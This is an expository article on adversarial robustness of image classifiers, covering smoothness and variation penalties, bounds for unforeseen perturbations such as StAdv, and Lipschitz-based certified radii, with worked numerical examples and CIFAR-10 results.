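# Smoothness penalties for robustness to unforeseen perturbations, and their cost in clean accuracy

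## Clean inputs, known perturbations and unforeseen ones

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone alters its inputs to cause mistakes. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, because a change too small for a person to notice can make a neural network misclassify a photograph. The standard defence, training the network on altered images, works fairly well against the kind of alteration used in training but often fails against other kinds. A smoothness penalty is an extra term in the training objective that grows when the network's output changes quickly with its input. Researchers add one hoping that resistance to one kind of alteration will extend to kinds absent from training, but it usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

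A classifier takes an input x and picks one class from a fixed list. In most experiments on smoothness penalties, the input is a picture from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. Each picture has 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has three colour values, so the network receives 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to between 0 and 1. It computes ten raw class scores, called logits, and picks the class with the highest logit.

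Training needs a measure of error that changes gradually, and the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the correct class. Suppose there are only three classes, and a picture of a cat gets logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and −1 for ship. The probability of cat is about 0.71 and the loss is about 0.35. If an alteration to the picture swaps the cat and dog logits, the loss rises to about 1.35 and the answer becomes dog.

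### Perturbation sets and adversarial training

A perturbation set, which papers call a threat model, contains all the altered versions of each input that an attacker is allowed to use. Two sets are common in work on CIFAR-10. The ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 lets the attacker change every colour value independently by up to 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image. The ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 limits the Euclidean length of the whole change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each value) to at most 0.5.

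Neither ball contains the other. Moving all 3,072 values by the full 8 steps produces a change of Euclidean length 1.74, more than three times what the ℓ2 ball allows. An ℓ2 attacker can move a single colour value by about 127 steps, not just 8, if the others stay unchanged. So even with these two simple sets, a defence against one leaves part of the other uncovered.

Adversarial training means training on the worst altered version of each image that a search can find in the perturbation set. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a minimum over a maximum. With θ for the network's parameters, y for the correct class and S(x) for the perturbation set around x, the aim is

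min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in S(x) of loss(θ, x′, y) ].

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the trainer's. Nobody can solve the inner one exactly for a large network, so trainers approximate it with projected gradient descent, or PGD, which goes like this:

1. Start from a random point in the perturbation set around the image.
2. Compute how the loss changes with each colour value, and take a short step in the direction that raises the loss fastest. In an ℓ∞ ball that means moving every value up or down by the same amount, according to the sign of its gradient. In an ℓ2 ball the step follows the gradient itself.
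3. If the step has left the perturbation set, go back to the nearest point inside it. Then repeat from step 2.

The trainer updates the parameters on the resulting image as if it were an ordinary training example. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, guarantees that this update lowers the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the maximum is exact. Neither condition holds for a real network, so Mądry and colleagues had to rely on experiment. When they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around a single image, the final losses were close together, with no outliers. This makes it plausible that PGD usually gets near the worst case, but it does not rule out an isolated worse point that gradient-based search fails to find.

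Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a model classifies correctly. In their 2017 CIFAR-10 results, their wide network had a clean accuracy of 95.2% after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training at ℓ∞ radius 8/255. Robust accuracy is the share of test images still classified correctly under the worst perturbation an attack finds in a given set. The adversarially trained network's robust accuracy was 50.0% against PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% against PGD with 20. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value because a better search can find perturbations that a weaker one misses. Evaluators now mostly use stronger batteries of attacks, such as AutoAttack for ℓp balls.

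An attacker may also have several kinds of perturbation to choose from. Union accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every attack on a stated list. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) preferred it to average accuracy over the attacks for measuring security, since a real attacker picks whichever attack works on the image at hand. Union accuracy can never exceed the accuracy under the worst single attack, and it is usually lower because different attacks succeed on different images. However, it can miss failures that occur only when the listed attacks are combined. Tramèr and Boneh also built an attack that combines weakened pixel noise with a weakened rotation, and it can fool a model that withstands each of the two alone.

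### Attacks beyond the usual balls

The simplest unforeseen perturbation is a larger version of one used in training. In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) trained models at the two radii above and attacked them at the larger radii of 12/255 and 1. Most other attacks in this literature change images in ways that ℓp distance measures poorly.

*Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) introduces StAdv, an attack that moves pixels without changing their colours. Each pixel in the altered picture takes its colour from a slightly displaced position in the original, and a penalty on differences between neighbouring displacements keeps the warping smooth. *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) introduces the ReColor attack (originally ReColorAdv), which leaves pixels in place and applies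 one smooth function to all their colours, so that all the reds may shift a little towards pink together. This uniform change is harder to notice than separate changes to each pixel, so it can be larger.

Wasserstein attacks limit the total brightness moved between pixels, weighted by the distance it moves. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, use a six-pixel picture to show how this differs from an ℓ∞ limit. Shifting the picture one pixel to the right changes some values by the maximum, though no brightness moves far. Making the whole picture greyer changes each value only slightly but moves brightness across half the image. On CIFAR-10, an attack allowed to move the equivalent of 10% of the brightness by one pixel reduced an ordinary classifier's accuracy from 94.7% to 3%.

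Perceptual attacks are designed to limit how much change a person would see. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) measures the distance between two images with LPIPS, which compares their internal activations in a neural network. Its two attacks search within a limit on that distance. PPGD adapts the three steps of PGD, while LPA, the stronger attack, adds a penalty when the distance exceeds the limit.

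The last item, ImageNet-UA, is a suite of attacks. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) describes a version with eight core attacks. They overlay wood grain, snowflakes, striped noise or coloured polygons, shift colour channels within horizontal bars, pixelate blocks, warp the image, or alter it in the compressed JPEG format. PGD tunes each effect's settings, such as the brightness of individual snowflakes, and the limit applies to those settings. The headline score averages the results for the eight attacks, so it can be fairly high even when one of them succeeds nearly every time.

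### What counts as unforeseen

Dai and colleagues formally defined "unforeseen" in 2022. Their definition compares the source set, which is the set of perturbations used in training, with the target set, which is the set the attacker uses at test time. The adversary is foreseen when the source set contains the target set. The worst-case loss over the target set then cannot exceed the worst-case loss over the source set, so good results in training carry over. The adversary is unforeseen when the target set contains the source set and other perturbations as well. The worst-case loss over the target set is then at least as high as over the source set, and the definitions put no limit on how much higher it can be.

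Most papers use "unforeseen" more loosely. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) introduced the term in an earlier version of the ImageNet-UA paper, for any attack that the defence's designer did not know about and that leaves the true label unchanged. In this sense, an attack is unforeseen if it was absent from training, whether or not the target set contains the source set. For a model trained on ℓ2 perturbations, StAdv alone is therefore unforeseen in the loose sense. To meet the formal definition, the attacker must have both StAdv and the ℓ2 ball available.

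In their main tests, Dai and colleagues combined every new attack with the source attack, so their StAdv column counts only images the model classifies correctly under both. The follow-up, *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025), drops the requirement that one perturbation set contain the other and reports accuracy under StAdv alone.

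Perceptual training is harder to classify. On ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet, Laidlaw and colleagues trained a model on LPIPS perturbations and got 32.5% union accuracy over five attacks absent from training, against 12.3% for ℓ2 training and 0.5% for ℓ∞ training. This is a real gain in the loose sense, but the LPIPS set already contains a large part of the perturbations those attacks can produce, as the 2022 paper points out, so in the formal sense much of this was foreseen. Both usages are meant to pick out perturbations that lie in the target set but outside the source set, and that is the useful meaning of "unforeseen perturbation".

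### How badly an ordinary defence fails

As a baseline, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 using plain adversarial training on ℓ2 perturbations of radius 0.5, with no smoothness penalty.

| Test on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clean images | 91.17% |
| ℓ2, radius 0.5 (the source set) | 69.7% |
| ReColor | 44.94% |
| ℓ∞, radius 8/255 | 28.41% |
| StAdv | 2.08% |
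| Union of the four attacks | 1.24% |

The model classifies about 70% of images correctly under the attack it was trained on, but only 2% under StAdv, which gently warps the image. Union accuracy, the share of images classified correctly under every attack, is lower still, so some of the images classified correctly under StAdv are misclassified under another attack.

Not every new attack does this much damage. In a second run of the same baseline, which the paper tested against twelve attacks, accuracy was 80.30% under the colour-shifting Glitch attack and 70.85% under Wood, both above the 70.02% for the ℓ2 attack itself. Under StAdv it was 0.79%. Accuracy averaged 44.25% over the twelve attacks, but the union accuracy was 0.10%, so the average is a poor guide to robustness against all of them together.

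Stronger training against a known perturbation can make a network less robust to unforeseen ones. When Kang and colleagues raised the radius of ℓ∞ training on ImageNet-100 from 8 to 32 steps, the score for robustness to ℓ∞ attacks rose from 82.6 to 88.1, on a scale where 100 matches a model trained on the attack being tested. The mean score over six other attacks fell from 42.2 to 31.8, and clean accuracy fell from 79.8% to 70.8%. The stronger training apparently overfitted the network to ℓ∞ perturbations.

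One could train on every known attack at once, but Tramèr and Boneh found that models trained on several kinds of perturbation usually had error rates 5 to 10 percentage points higher than models trained on each kind alone. They also proved that, for a simple artificial classification task, no classifier can do better than guessing, on average, against small ℓ∞ and small ℓ1 perturbations together (ℓ1 distance adds up the absolute changes). That task is far simpler than classifying photographs, so the proof shows only that such conflicts can exist, but the experiments suggest that milder ones occur. Training also cannot include attacks that nobody has invented yet.

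Progress on robustness to unforeseen perturbations has been slow. Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, cite a benchmark on which the best defence kept 3.3% accuracy against the attack that reduced its accuracy most. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (September 2026) reviewed training on several threats, new training objectives, larger models and ensembles, and still described the gains as limited. Smoothness penalties are appealing because they need no list of future attacks, and in the 2025 paper they raise accuracy under StAdv well above the baseline.

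### Slope, margin and distance

The case for smoothness starts from the Lipschitz constant, the largest possible ratio of the distance between two outputs to the distance between their inputs. For a function of one variable with a smooth graph, this is the steepest slope, up or down. The global Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio over all pairs of inputs, while the local constant considers only pairs near a particular input and can be much smaller.

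For example, a classifier might take a single number as input, compute a score, and answer "cat" when the score is above zero and "dog" when it is below. Suppose the score at some input x is a positive number m, and its slope never exceeds L in size. Moving a distance d from x can lower the score by at most L × d, so the score stays positive and the answer stays "cat" as long as d is smaller than m/L. With m = 2 and L = 4, this safe distance is 0.5, and doubling L would halve it.

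The same argument works for a network with ten classes and 3,072 inputs. The score becomes the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit, which is called the margin, and L becomes the Lipschitz constant of that difference. A lower L helps only if m does not shrink along with it. For example, dividing all the logits by ten makes L ten times smaller but leaves m/L unchanged.

The guarantee also depends on how distance is measured. If L limits change per unit of ℓ2 distance, then m = 2 and L = 4 protect an image against every perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below 0.5, including kinds that nobody anticipated during training. But shifting an image sideways by one pixel, which a viewer would hardly notice, can move it much further than 0.5 in ℓ2 distance, and the bound gives no guarantee at that distance.

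## Deciding whether smoothness can carry over to unseen attacks

In 2022, Dai and colleagues avoided the limits of ℓ2 distance by measuring smoothness by variation, which is how far a network's outputs can spread over a whole perturbation set, however far apart the altered images are. If variation is small over the attacker's set (the target set), an unforeseen perturbation cannot raise the loss much above its level in training. But the trainer knows only the source set, so the argument also requires a link between variation over the source and target sets.

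### Two gaps between training and attack

A network can do worse under attack than in training because it meets new images or because it meets new perturbations. Write S for the source set and T for the target set. Let L_S(f) be the worst-case loss of network f over S, averaged over all the images that the task could supply, and let L̂_S(f) be the same average over the training images only. The trainer sees L̂_S(f) but cares about L_T(f). Adding and subtracting L_S(f) separates the two causes:

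L_T(f) − L̂_S(f) = [L_T(f) − L_S(f)] + [L_S(f) − L̂_S(f)].

The left bracket is the perturbation-set gap, and the right bracket is the sampling gap, which comes from having a limited number of training images.

Theorists understand the sampling gap fairly well. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) proves that robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor, for any perturbation set. The proof uses the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) framework, which counts the examples a learner needs to reach low error with high probability. The result applies to the best possible learning algorithm for two-class problems, so it doesn't guarantee the same for PGD training on CIFAR-10. It also assumes that the learner knows the perturbation set.

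More images of the same kind do not reduce the perturbation-set gap, which a change of radius alone can create. In CIFAR-10 tests, *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* found that networks trained at one radius perform substantially worse at another.

### The variation bound

The network can be written as f(x) = g(h(x)), where h is a feature extractor and g is the top classifier. The variation V(h, N) is the largest ℓ2 distance between the features of any two altered versions of the same image in a set N, averaged over images. In most of the 2022 experiments, h is the entire network and g leaves its input unchanged, so the features are the logits.

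Theorem 4.2 of the 2022 paper then limits the perturbation-set gap. If T contains S,

L_T(f) − L_S(f) ≤ ρ × σ × V(h, T),

where ρ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss as a function of the logits, and σ is the Lipschitz constant of the top classifier. The proof is short.

1. Write the gap as one average over images: the largest loss at any x₁ in T(x), minus the largest loss at any x₂ in S(x).
2. Replace the worst x₂ with any other point of S(x). This subtracts a smaller loss, or an equal one, so the result can only grow. The gap is therefore at most the average of the largest value of loss(f(x₁), y) − loss(f(x₂), y) over all x₁ in T(x) and x₂ in S(x).
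3. The loss changes by at most ρ times the distance between the logits, so the gap is at most ρ times the average of the largest ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖.
4. The top classifier stretches distances by at most σ, so the gap is at most ρσ times the average of the largest ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖.
5. Every x₂ in S(x) also belongs to T(x). Letting x₂ range over all of T(x) can only raise the maximum, and the average is now V(h, T).

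For cross-entropy loss, ρ is √2, and *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) gives a short proof. The gradient of the loss is the list of softmax probabilities minus a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Each list contains non-negative numbers that sum to 1, and two such lists are never more than √2 apart. In the earlier three-class example, swapping the cat and dog logits moves the logit vector by √2, so the loss could rise by at most 2, and it rose by 1.

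Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022) illustrate the role of σ with an experiment in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*. They took a network already trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-100 (a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes), froze its features, and trained only a new last layer for CIFAR-10. A penalty on that layer's weights reduced their largest row norm from 4.4 to 2.1. The difference between adversarial and clean loss fell from 0.74 to 0.46, although the features were as variable as before.

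### Linking the source set to the target set

Nobody can compute V(h, T) without knowing T. Dai and colleagues got around this with an idea from Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, who studied models trained on data from some environments and tested on data from others. An expansion function s turns a limit on source variation into a limit on target variation. It must increase with its input, never fall below it, equal zero at zero, and approach zero as its input does. And for every feature extractor h that the trainer might end up with, it must satisfy

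V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S)).

If such a function exists, the perturbation-set gap is at most ρσ × s(V(h, S)). The theoretical case for a variation penalty is that s is increasing, so the trainer can lower this bound by reducing variation over the source set, without knowing T or the formula for s.

The expansion function's behaviour at zero matters most. If the source set contains only the clean image, there is only one point to compare, so every extractor has zero source variation. s(0) must also be zero, but any extractor that responds to a perturbation in T has positive target variation. No expansion function therefore exists unless we allow only extractors with constant output, which are useless. A variation penalty needs some perturbed images to measure any variation.

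Ye and colleagues describe a failure with the same cause in their own setting. In every training environment, one digit appears on a red background and another on a blue one, but in the unseen environments the colours are swapped. A colour detector is perfectly stable across the training environments, but that stability does not predict how it behaves elsewhere.

### A linear example

We can work out the expansion function by hand for a linear extractor h(x) = Wx, where x holds the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 picture and W is a matrix of weights. The norm ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector.

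Two points in an ℓ2 ball of radius r are at most 2r apart, so W maps them to points at most 2r‖W‖ apart. Two points at opposite ends of the ball, along the direction that W stretches most, reach this bound, so the variation is exactly 2r‖W‖. It doubles from ‖W‖ at radius 0.5 to 2‖W‖ at radius 1, so s(z) = 2z.

If the source is still the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 but the target also includes the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255, the corners of the ℓ∞ ball lie √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, from the clean picture in ℓ2 distance. Both balls fit inside an ℓ2 ball of that radius, so the target variation is at most 3.48‖W‖, and s(z) = 3.5z is enough. An extractor reaches this bound if the direction it stretches most changes all the colour values equally.

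The multiplier is larger in the other direction. It can be as high as 15.9 when the ℓ∞ ball is the source and the ℓ2 ball is added to the target. An extractor that reads a single colour value reaches this limit, because the ℓ2 attacker can change that value by about 127 steps and the ℓ∞ attacker by only 8.

The limit also grows with image size. With the same two radii, the limit for an ℓ2 source would rise from 3.5 to about 24 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Dai and colleagues saw this growth in small simulations with 100 random linear extractors. Going from ℓ2 radius 0.01 to ℓ∞ radius 0.05 multiplied variation by up to about 21 with 25 inputs and 39 with 100 inputs, against theoretical limits of 25 and 50.

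They also proved that a straight-line expansion function exists for any pair of ℓp balls if the extractor is linear and W does not stretch some directions vastly more than others. For linear extractors, though, existence is a weak requirement, and the size of the multiplier is what matters in practice. Any two pictures with colour values between 0 and 1 are at most about 55 apart in ℓ2 distance, so even an attacker who could replace the cat with any picture would multiply the variation by only about 55.

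### Predicted and true losses

Dai and colleagues estimated the multiplier for real networks by measuring source and target variation on many versions of ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network. Their estimate was the slope of the shallowest line through the origin that had every measured point on or below it. The slope was 1.72 for a source of ℓ∞ radius 8/255 and a target of ℓ∞ radius 16/255.

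The bound then gives a predicted target loss. A ResNet-18 trained without the penalty had a source loss of 0.93 and a source variation of 4.90, so the predicted target loss is 0.93 + √2 × 1.72 × 4.90, or about 12.85. The true target loss was 2.44. With the penalty, source variation fell to 0.98 and source loss rose to 1.26, so the predicted target loss is 3.64. The true target loss was 1.76. The paper reports the same comparison for six pairs of source and target.

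| Source set | Target | Predicted loss, no penalty | True loss, no penalty | Predicted loss, with penalty | True loss, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ∞, 16/255 | 12.85 | 2.44 | 3.64 | 1.76 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 7.86 | 0.93 | 2.64 | 1.27 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | StAdv | 9.87 | 5.13 | 3.05 | 2.11 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 18.52 | 2.65 | 5.38 | 1.77 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ2, 1 | 1.91 | 1.93 | 1.16 | 1.51 |
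| ℓ2, 0.5 | StAdv | 16.51 | 12.26 | 4.88 | 2.10 |

These numbers are poor forecasts. A network that gave all ten classes equal logits would have a loss of ln 10, about 2.30, on any image under any attack. Ten of the twelve predictions are higher than that, so they do not guarantee a better loss than guessing. The other two, for the ℓ2 ball of radius 1, are lower than the true losses, which should be impossible for an upper limit.

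Some of the looseness comes from using a straight line. At high source variation, measured target variation grew more slowly than the line, so the line overshoots most for networks trained without the penalty. Dai and colleagues suggest that a logarithmic curve might fit better. The distance between logits is also a crude proxy for loss, because raising all ten logits by the same amount can move them a long way without changing the loss.

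The direction of the effect is more encouraging, since the penalty lowered the true target loss in five of the six pairs. For StAdv with an ℓ2 source, the loss fell from 12.26 to 2.10. The exception was a network trained on ℓ∞ perturbations, with the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 as the target. Without the penalty, that network's target loss equalled its source loss, so there was no gap to close, and the penalty raised the target loss from 0.93 to 1.27.

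### A small gap can hide a high loss

The theorem limits only the difference between the two losses, so both can be high. The network with equal logits has zero variation and therefore no gap between source and target, but it is right only one time in ten. A strong enough penalty can push a real network towards this state.

In the first row of the table, the penalty reduced the gap between source and target loss from 1.51 to 0.50. But the source loss rose by 0.33, so the target loss fell by only 0.68. Judging the benefit by the gap alone would overestimate it by about half.

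Ye and colleagues dealt with this problem by defining an expansion function that has to cover only "informative" features, those that distinguish the classes to at least some minimum degree. They also recommend using both validation accuracy and variation to choose between trained models. The 2022 definition has no informativeness condition, and the adversarial loss in the training objective keeps the network from becoming constant.

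### Two sharper bounds

The variation bound is wasteful even in the simplest case. When S and T are the same set the gap is zero, but the bound is still ρσ × V(h, S). The waste enters at the second step of the proof, which allows the least favourable x₂ in the source set. In fact any x₂ is a valid choice, because the true expression subtracts the largest source loss and so subtracts at least as much as the loss at any particular point. In an appendix, Dai and colleagues choose the x₂ whose features are nearest to those of x₁:

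L_T(f) − L_S(f) ≤ ρσ × average over x of [ max over x₁ in T(x) of min over x₂ in S(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ].

The quantity in brackets is the directed Hausdorff distance from T(x) to S(x), measured between features. It is the largest distance from any target perturbation to its nearest source perturbation, and it is zero when the two sets are equal. In the linear example with ℓ2 radii of 0.5 and 1, it is 0.5‖W‖, a quarter of the target variation of 2‖W‖. Computing it requires the target set, so a trainer cannot use it as a penalty against unknown attacks, but it can help judge afterwards which known attacks lie far from the source set.

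The 2022 theorem also assumes that T contains S. Theorem 3.1 of the 2025 paper by Dai and colleagues takes any two perturbation sets and measures distances from the clean logits. If the loss is higher over T than over S, then with probability at least 1 − p,

L_T(h) − L_S(h) ≤ ρ × average over n images of [ max over x′ in T(x) of ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖ + max over x′ in S(x) of ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖ ] + D.

Here h gives the logits. The proof uses the triangle inequality, by which the distance between two perturbed logit vectors is at most the sum of their distances from the clean logits. In the linear example the bracket equals 1.5‖W‖, which is between the Hausdorff distance and the target variation. If S or T contains only the clean image, one term vanishes and the bound compares clean loss with the loss under a single attack. Nern and colleagues had already proved this case. A companion result in the 2025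 paper bounds the gap between clean loss and the loss under both attacks together.

D accounts for the error from using n sampled images instead of all possible ones. The paper gives D as M√(ln(2/p)/(2n)), where M is the largest possible loss. With 10,000 images and p = 0.05, D is about 0.014M. This formula is correct when one set contains the other. Otherwise, the difference between the two losses on an image can be positive or negative, which doubles its possible range, so D should also be doubled, though it is still small compared with M.

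The proof requires a network fixed before the n images are drawn, so the distances must be measured on fresh images, and a low penalty on the training images is not enough. The loss must also have an upper bound and a finite Lipschitz constant. Cross-entropy is unbounded in general. The 2025 paper points to the 0–1 loss, which counts mistakes, but that loss jumps at the boundary between classes and so has no finite Lipschitz constant. Cross-entropy capped at some maximum value meets both requirements on the loss.

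The 2025 bound is probably loose too. Nern and colleagues tested their version on six combinations of pretraining data and task. The bound was about 12 to 55 times the true difference in loss, though the two tended to rise and fall together. Dai and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2025 when they took a network trained on ℓ2 perturbations and trained it further to resist StAdv. The gap between clean loss and loss under the two attacks rose and fell with the logit distances, and a smoothness penalty kept both lower.

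In those runs, the gap between clean loss and loss under attack widened during training, with or without the penalty. With the penalty, both losses fell, but clean loss fell faster, so the network improved even as the gap grew. Without the penalty, loss under attack rose.

The main difficulty remains even without the superset assumption, because the bound adds a term for S to a term for T, and a penalty computed on S directly lowers only the S term. Whether the T term also falls depends on the network, and guaranteeing that it will requires something like an expansion function.

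### What 315 trained networks can prove

The fitted lines are the evidence that expansion functions exist for neural networks. For each source set, Dai and colleagues trained 15 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, with and without the penalty, and saved each at 21 points during training, which gave 315 networks to measure. The lines' slopes can be compared with those for a linear extractor.

| Source set | Target set | Multiplier for a linear extractor | Fitted slope for ResNet-18 |
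|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ2, 1 | 2 | 1.14 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | source plus ℓ∞, 8/255 | at most 3.5 | 16.12 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ∞, 16/255 | 2 | 1.72 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | source plus ℓ2, 0.5 | at most 15.9 | 1.00 |

A line of this kind can be drawn for any finite set of networks with non-zero source variation, using the largest ratio of target variation to source variation as the slope. But an expansion function has to cover every network that training could produce, and a network outside these 315 might lie above the line. The variety among the 315 is also limited, because they share one architecture and one dataset, and many are snapshots of the same run.

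Dai and colleagues say it is unclear whether an expansion function exists for neural networks, but suggest that one might, because networks such as ResNet-18 are piecewise linear and linear extractors have one. However, piecewise linearity alone does not guarantee an expansion function. Suppose the input is a single number between 0 and 1, the source set allows changes of up to 0.5, and the target set allows changes of up to 1. Let h(x) be zero up to x = 1.5 and rise with slope k beyond it, which a single ReLU unit can compute. Source perturbations cannot move an input past 1.5, so the source variation is zero. Target perturbations can move any input above 0.5 past 1.5, so the target variation grows without limit as k increases. An expansion function can therefore exist only if training rules out networks like this one.

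Adversarial training may even encourage a mild form of the same behaviour, since it trains a network to be flat inside the source set but does not constrain it outside. That might help explain the slope of 16.12, which is more than four times the linear limit, but only in part, because 300 untrained networks with random weights gave a slope of 13.43 for the same pair.

The measurements are also uncertain because they rely on a PGD-style search for the two outputs furthest apart, which can miss the true extremes. The impossible predictions for the ℓ2 ball of radius 1 suggest that it did. With the penalty, the loss rose by 0.66 between radius 0.5 and radius 1, so by Theorem 4.2 the target variation must have been at least 0.66/√2, or 0.47. The source variation was 0.20, so the ratio was at least 2.3, about twice the fitted slope of 1.14. The search probably missed much of the variation at the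 larger radius.

Assuming a straight-line relationship between source and target variation can also make the penalty look more effective than it is. Dai and colleagues measured 60 networks with StAdv as the source set and found that the ratio of target to source variation was much higher for networks with low source variation than for the rest. A penalty pushes networks towards low source variation, where target variation falls by a smaller proportion than source variation does.

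## Penalising the Lipschitz constant or the input gradient

Unlike a variation penalty, the oldest smoothness penalties need no source set. They limit how steeply the output changes with the input, either everywhere, through the global Lipschitz constant, or only near the training images, through derivatives. Global control can guarantee that no attack within a certain ℓ2 distance changes the answer, but it usually lowers clean accuracy a lot. Local control lowers it less but gives no such guarantee.

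### A limit for the whole network

A feedforward network alternates linear layers, which multiply their input by a matrix of weights, with simple functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is the norm ‖W‖ from the earlier linear example, also called the spectral norm. ReLU never moves two vectors further apart, so its constant is 1. When one layer feeds the next, the constant of the pair is at most the product of their constants. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a systematic review, states the resulting bound for a network with K weight matrices:

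L ≤ ‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖ × … × ‖W_K‖.

The product of the layers' spectral norms is easy to compute but can be far higher than the true Lipschitz constant. Suppose a network has a single input x and two hidden ReLU units, one receiving x and the other −x, and outputs the first unit minus the second. The output always equals x, so the true constant is 1. But each of the two weight matrices has a spectral norm of √2, so the product is 2. The product is too high because the two units are never on together, which the spectral norms don't reflect. A chain of ten such networks still returns x, but its product bound is 1,024. Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018) warn in *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust* that the gap can grow exponentially with the number of layers because the product leaves out the activation functions.

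Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is impractical, because the problem is NP-hard even for two-layer networks, as Scaman and Virmaux (2018) proved in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*. Bounds tighter than the product bound do exist. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the product bound does not use the fact that ReLU's slope always lies between 0 and 1.

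*Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks* (Yin and Lesage-Landry, 2026) adds a tighter bound of this kind, from semidefinite programming, to the training objective. The method fixes the output weights and which hidden units are on for each training example. This makes the remaining problem convex, so a solver can find its best solution, which is never worse than the starting network. On some regression datasets, the new networks were more accurate and more robust to PGD. But the method covers only networks with one hidden layer, and the product remains the usual choice for large networks.

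### Penalty or built-in limit

To control the product, a trainer needs every layer's spectral norm after every update. Power iteration supplies a cheap estimate:

1. Start with a random vector v, compute Wv, and rescale the result to length 1. Call it u.
2. Compute Wᵀu, where Wᵀ is W with rows and columns swapped, and rescale it to get a new v.
3. Take uᵀWv as the estimate of the norm, and repeat from the new v if necessary.

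Each round turns v towards the direction that W stretches most. Suppose W stretches one axis by 3 and the other by 1, and v starts halfway between them. After one round its components are in the ratio 9 to 1, and after two rounds 81 to 1. The estimate is 2.86 after the first round and 3.00 after the second. Weights change little between updates, so a trainer can keep v and run a single round per update.

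*Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning* (2017) uses these estimates in a penalty equal to λ/2 times the sum of the squared norms. Each update then weakens the direction that each layer stretches most. For a convolutional layer, which applies the same small filter all over the image, the method flattens the filter into a matrix and takes the matrix's norm. With a 3 by 3 filter, the layer's true norm can be up to three times as high, because each pixel can appear in nine overlapping patches. The matrix norm is good enough for a penalty, but a guarantee needs a correction factor.

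A penalty also lets a layer keep a large norm if doing so reduces the classification loss by more than it adds to the penalty. *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization* (2018) instead builds the limit into the network by dividing each weight matrix by max(1, σ/β), where σ is the matrix's estimated norm and β is the cap. A matrix with norm 3 and a cap of 1.5 is halved, while one whose norm is already below the cap is unchanged. If every cap is 1, the product bound stays at 1 throughout training.

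When only a layer's largest stretch factor is capped, the others can still fall far below 1, and gradients then shrink as they pass back through many layers. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses nearly orthogonal layers, which keep all the stretch factors close to 1. It repeatedly replaces the matrix M with 1.5M − 0.5MMᵀM, which takes a stretch factor of 0.5 to 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. It also replaces ReLU with GroupSort, which preserves the length of the gradient because it sorts small groups of values instead of setting some to zero. Training takes about twice as long as for an ordinary network, but the finished network runs at normal speed.

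### The certified radius

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, used the Lipschitz constant to compute a safe distance for each image. The earlier safe distance was m/L, with m for the margin and L for the Lipschitz constant of the margin itself. If L is instead the constant of the whole list of logits, a factor of √2 comes in:

1. A perturbation of ℓ2 length d moves the whole list of logits by a distance of at most Ld.
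2. The gap between the correct logit and any other is a difference of two entries. Moving the list by a distance r changes that difference by at most √2 × r, which happens when one entry falls by r/√2 and the other rises by r/√2.
3. The gap therefore shrinks by at most √2 × Ld, and the answer cannot change while this is less than m.

The certified radius is m/(√2 × L). In the earlier three-class example, where the margin m is 1, a Lipschitz constant L of 4 gives a certified radius of about 0.18. Certifying a radius of 0.5 with the same L would take a margin of 2.83. If the true constant is 4 but the product bound gives 40, the certified radius falls to about 0.018. Overestimating L shrinks the certified radius but leaves the certificate valid, while underestimating it can make the certificate false.

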